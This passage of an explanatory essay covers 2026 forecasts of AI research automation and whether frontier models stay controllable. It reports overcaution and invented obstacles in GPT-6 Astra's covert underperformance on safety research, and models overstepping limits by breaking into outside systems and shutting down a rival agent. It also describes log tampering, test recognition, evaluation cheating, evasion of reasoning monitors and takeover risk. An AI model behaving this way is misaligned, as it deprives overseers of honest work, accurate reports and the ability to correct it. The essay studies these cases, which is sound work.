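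In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than the scenario had, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, still gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI ones.

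METR's report reversed the trend. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI came five months earlier than in their original scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

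They checked the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in Anthropic's own automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
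| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Most of them are based on METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The productivity row depends on the kind of staff survey that METR considered very weak.

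The full model had given the present a very low probability, so for the last row the group kept only the few simulated histories that matched it. In most of them, AI already has good research judgment, which is why they reach the milestone so soon. If 1.7 is too high, or came from something the model leaves out, these are the wrong histories to rely on. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the model gave a later date. Lifland and colleagues say their search for what went wrong is preliminary.

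Research judgment may not improve as steadily as scores do. In the tests with unpublished papers, agents ran experiments well but abandoned good ideas too soon and made poor use of criticism. Extrapolating recent progress in a straight line means assuming that agents will overcome these weaknesses as fast as the trend requires. thezvi, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%.

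### A loop five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for his early forecasts about solar power, reached nearly the opposite conclusion six weeks before METR's report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

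The strength of the loop can be defined as the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes. The loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak to do so has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A breakthrough worth 10 units would then lead to 1 to 2 more, those would lead to at most 0.4, and the effect would die out after adding 11% to 25% to the original gain. This simplifies Naam's calculation, but it shows how AI could make a real contribution to its own progress without setting off an explosion.

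Naam argues that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also thinks real AI research is much harder than the tests, and that the gains in progress are much smaller than the impressive figures for AI's output.

He wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR later found acceleration at Anthropic, using data he couldn't have seen. His main claim still stands, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing while its compute was still growing, not the strength of the feedback loop.

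Naam's first threshold is close to what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no extra people or chips. Running away is closer to what the paper calls an explosion. Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't show that the company has passed either threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its progress would continue to accelerate, hold steady or fade if it stopped buying chips and hiring people.

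Naam's estimate describes the AI of September 2026, which people were still directing, so it also doesn't show that the loop will stay weak. Most growth models that allow an explosion start from the point when AI can do all of the research, and the loop should get stronger as AI takes over the tasks that delay the rest. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be the next to do so.

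### Christiano's warning

In November Christiano gave three days of talks on the state of AI and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to thezvi's summary, Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until methods for aligning and securing AI are much better.

Much of this follows from what Christiano wrote in 2018, though it may sound like a shift to Yudkowsky's view. Christiano expected weaker AI to speed up research before stronger AI existed, and each doubling of the field's speed to take less time than the last. Anthropic's record looks like the start of that pattern. Useful models came first, then agents that assist researchers, and the pace of improvement rose over a year, without a small team suddenly building a superintelligence.

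Christiano's economic prediction looks less likely to hold. World output has come nowhere near the four-year doubling that he expected to see first, and if AI took over in 2027, that doubling would never happen. In that case, AI research would have sped up gradually, as Christiano argued, but the economy outside the laboratories would have changed too little to serve as a warning, as Yudkowsky argued. Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff like this one.

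Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's report is strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. They follow one another's work closely and reacted to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

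Opinion was more divided shortly before the acceleration began. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to working as an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers knew their own systems better, but also had more reason to believe their work was important. The evidence since then supports their view that AI would soon speed up research at their own companies, but doesn't yet show who was right about explosive growth.

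### Telling a step from a loop

AI could double the pace of research once and then stop speeding it up, because the tasks people still do would limit further gains. To speed up research again, AI would have to take over some of those tasks, such as choosing experiments. In a self-feeding process, this happens repeatedly, and each better model removes enough of the remaining delay to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

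Rodriguez describes the second case as two years of progress in one year, then two more in six months, two more in three months, and two more in six weeks. The last three steps would bring six years of progress in ten and a half months, compared with three years at a steady doubled pace.

One year of faster progress is consistent with both a one-time step up in the rate of progress and a feedback loop. A one-time step would make the trend line in scores steeper once, while a loop would keep making it steeper. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, which would favour a loop, but it isn't confident about what they mean. It also saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress within twelve months, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

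If Rodriguez's sequence began now, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress at its old rate in the next six months, compared with one year's worth if the current pace held. A difference that large should be visible in the scores by the middle of 2027, even though the present estimate is so uncertain.

Scores alone wouldn't identify the cause, since another large training run or a new method could also make them rise faster. A company could give similar research teams the same compute but different generations of its AI, and compare how much each team improves a model. If the advantage from newer AI grows with each generation, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If the newest AI helps no more than the one before it, the speed-up has probably levelled off. The company would have to repeat the experiment as research got harder, because even a bigger gain might not offset the added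 difficulty.

Generation times would also help show whether progress has sped up. Anthropic finished three unreleased models in roughly four months, which seems very fast, but companies can train several models at once. The important facts are how much of the research behind each model was done by its immediate predecessor, and how long that took. METR saw Anthropic's internal documents on autonomous contributions to research, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR learned from the company's data. McCandlish promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis, which could include generation times without revealing how any of the models work.

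## 2026: Whether the systems that came first are controllable

Faster progress would be less worrying if people could reliably direct the systems behind it. Drexler expected that people could stay in charge, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to insist on it because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. By late 2026 people had plenty of experience to test these expectations against, and most of it was good.

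### Mostly uneventful use

More than a billion people use AI, and nearly all of that use is uneventful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for exceptions in about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training. The search found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. In each, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and Claude got into systems belonging to outside organisations.

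Four incidents in 481 million transcripts understates the problem, because Claude had no chance to break into anything in most of them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search overlooked a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, so the search may have missed any incidents Claude misjudged.

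Developers can also hold a system back. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company probably lost a good part of its several-month lead by waiting, but that the delay gave many other companies time to secure their systems.

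Developers can also stop training. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

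METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources. In 25 of them an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent on the list effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. Some agents were close to being able to set up a small unauthorised copy of themselves, but keeping it running against a determined effort to shut it down appears to be well beyond them.

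Operators have been able to stop these systems and usually to correct them, but they have been much worse at predicting what the systems would do.

### Too limited to do much harm

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its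 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight, and the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

The conclusion of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends mainly on three claims: the models probably can't do much in secret, they probably have no severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they did have it. Anthropic is least confident about the safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to work against hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. METR accepted the conclusion mostly because of the first claim, the one that better models will undermine.

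Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model would try to do something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be able to, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, the risk rises to 2.5%, even with the same goals and safeguards. To get back to 0.05%, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two probabilities by a factor of fifty. In practice that would be even harder, because a more capable model is also better at getting around safeguards.

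A system can be safe because it is limited, or it can be controllable even though it is capable of great harm. Evidence that a limited system is safe doesn't show that a more dangerous one could be controlled. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own, however capable it becomes. Anthropic's models, by contrast, were limited in how much harm they could do only because the company hadn't yet built more capable ones.

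The risk report assessed only Claude Mythos 5 and one unreleased model, and Anthropic has since finished training two more. METR agreed in a separate November review that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but its conclusion also applied only to the models Anthropic had in mid-July.

Anthropic has also raised its own assessment of misalignment risk, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent. The tests used extreme situations, so they provide little evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. Anthropic lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

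### Tests that a model may recognise

To show that a capable system is controllable, developers need evidence of how it behaves when it could misbehave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built such a test, which checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that developers can make a model both more capable and more obedient.

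*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes that reading. It describes OpenAI's main test as a set of especially hard hacking problems with a second answer planted in the software around them. A model that recognised the trap would leave the second answer alone whether or not it would respect the same limit elsewhere. The post establishes that the test can't rule out faking, but doesn't establish that Astra was faking.

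Recognition of tests by models is a general problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen models notice they were being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that it thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. That would weaken METR's reason for reassurance too, since the judgment that a model is limited depends on tests.

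Standard alignment tests recently could not distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator Apollo Research.

Even rare misbehaviour can add up to many incidents. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If each agent ran one task and 1% of them broke a restriction, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 300 cases.

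Britain's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on hacking evaluations without being prompted to. The institute counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that a constant rate of cheating would become more dangerous as models improve, because they could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

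OpenAI's models show that AI can misbehave less often and still become harder to monitor. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but that models of its class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where people had instructed them to try. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations, was better at evading such monitors in some tests, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. For now, thezvi thinks, a monitor that sees both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

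### Poor work on safety research

In August 2026 OpenAI began to notice that GPT-6 Astra was strangely bad at safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

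OpenAI published its investigation in November. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company built pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both.

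Open refusals explain only a small part of the gap, which OpenAI checked by leaving out more and more of the attempts:

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without those where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore seems to accompany Astra's poor work even when the model never writes down a decision to do less. Much safety research looks dubious out of context, since it can involve training a model to evade monitoring or to attack another system. Marcus Williams, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspect but avoids refusing openly. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap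 50% larger, which fits his explanation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

OpenAI also couldn't find the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that stage rated quiet underperformance above both open refusal and finished work. A set of training examples also made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. When OpenAI subtracted that set's effect from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but other experiments didn't show that the examples alone had caused the gap.

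An overcautious model is less alarming than a hostile one, but the researcher Neel Nanda objected that a well-aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. In OpenAI's everyday work, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rate of holding back may be higher, because most of the underperformance in the experiment occurred without such a decision appearing in the model's reasoning.

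How hard the behaviour was to notice matters more for control than the motive behind it. OpenAI hadn't predicted the behaviour, and its monitors mostly missed it. People caught it because they knew roughly how long the work should take and had another model for comparison.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the strongest doubts about control come from people who work with unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for an Axios report in November. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others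 want to stop training new models.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and people who contact a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But some people have made similar complaints under their own names. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough (thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). thezvi adds that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction, so his criticism doesn't depend on expecting a superintelligence. Both companies are also investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though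 most aren't known to have caused real-world harm (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

Staff are also debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. This would stop outsiders from misusing them, but it wouldn't help if the danger comes from the model itself. As Anthropic's spokesperson said, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model inside an AI company may have access to training systems, research code and the tests for its successor, which would be more useful to a self-improving AI that escapes control than being deployed to the public.

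### Oversight by people who no longer do the work

Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find its faults. They lose the opportunity when an agent runs a whole experiment and reports only the result, and they lose the expertise more slowly. Researchers learn what a healthy training run looks like by running many and fixing the ones that fail. Someone who has only approved an agent's fixes may not recognize when the agent reports an invented obstacle.

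Pistillo and colleagues describe three ways delegation weakens oversight: AI filters what people see, agents produce more than people can check, and people may lose track of which goals an agent is pursuing once agents also choose the research questions. Filtering is already extensive at Anthropic, which reports that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

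That would be acceptable if the monitors reliably chose the right 50, just as a bank's fraud team doesn't need to read every transaction. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor safety work, and people will probably never see a fault that no monitor flags.

Companies also have an incentive to involve people less, as Gwern described. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a session that didn't have to wait could finish in about a fifth of the time.

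People still control the most important decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating some of these decisions soon, and consider this much riskier than delegating coding. A misaligned agent with such authority could steer research towards models that are harder to monitor, or influence its successor's training so that the new model shares its faults. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, although faster progress would leave people less time to notice.

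Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also speed up safety research. It has already done so in some cases. Anthropic's agents far outperformed two researchers on a problem about how people can train AI more capable than themselves, and later trained known faults out of models. If AI helped with oversight as much as with other work, people could delegate more and still understand what their systems were doing.

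However, both results came from problems with a clear score. Finding a fault that nobody has thought to measure is closer to the open-ended research that agents still do badly. Agents also have to help with safety research as readily as with other research, and GPT-6 Astra didn't. The experiment that closed this gap suggests that developers can correct such a bias, but only after somebody has noticed it.
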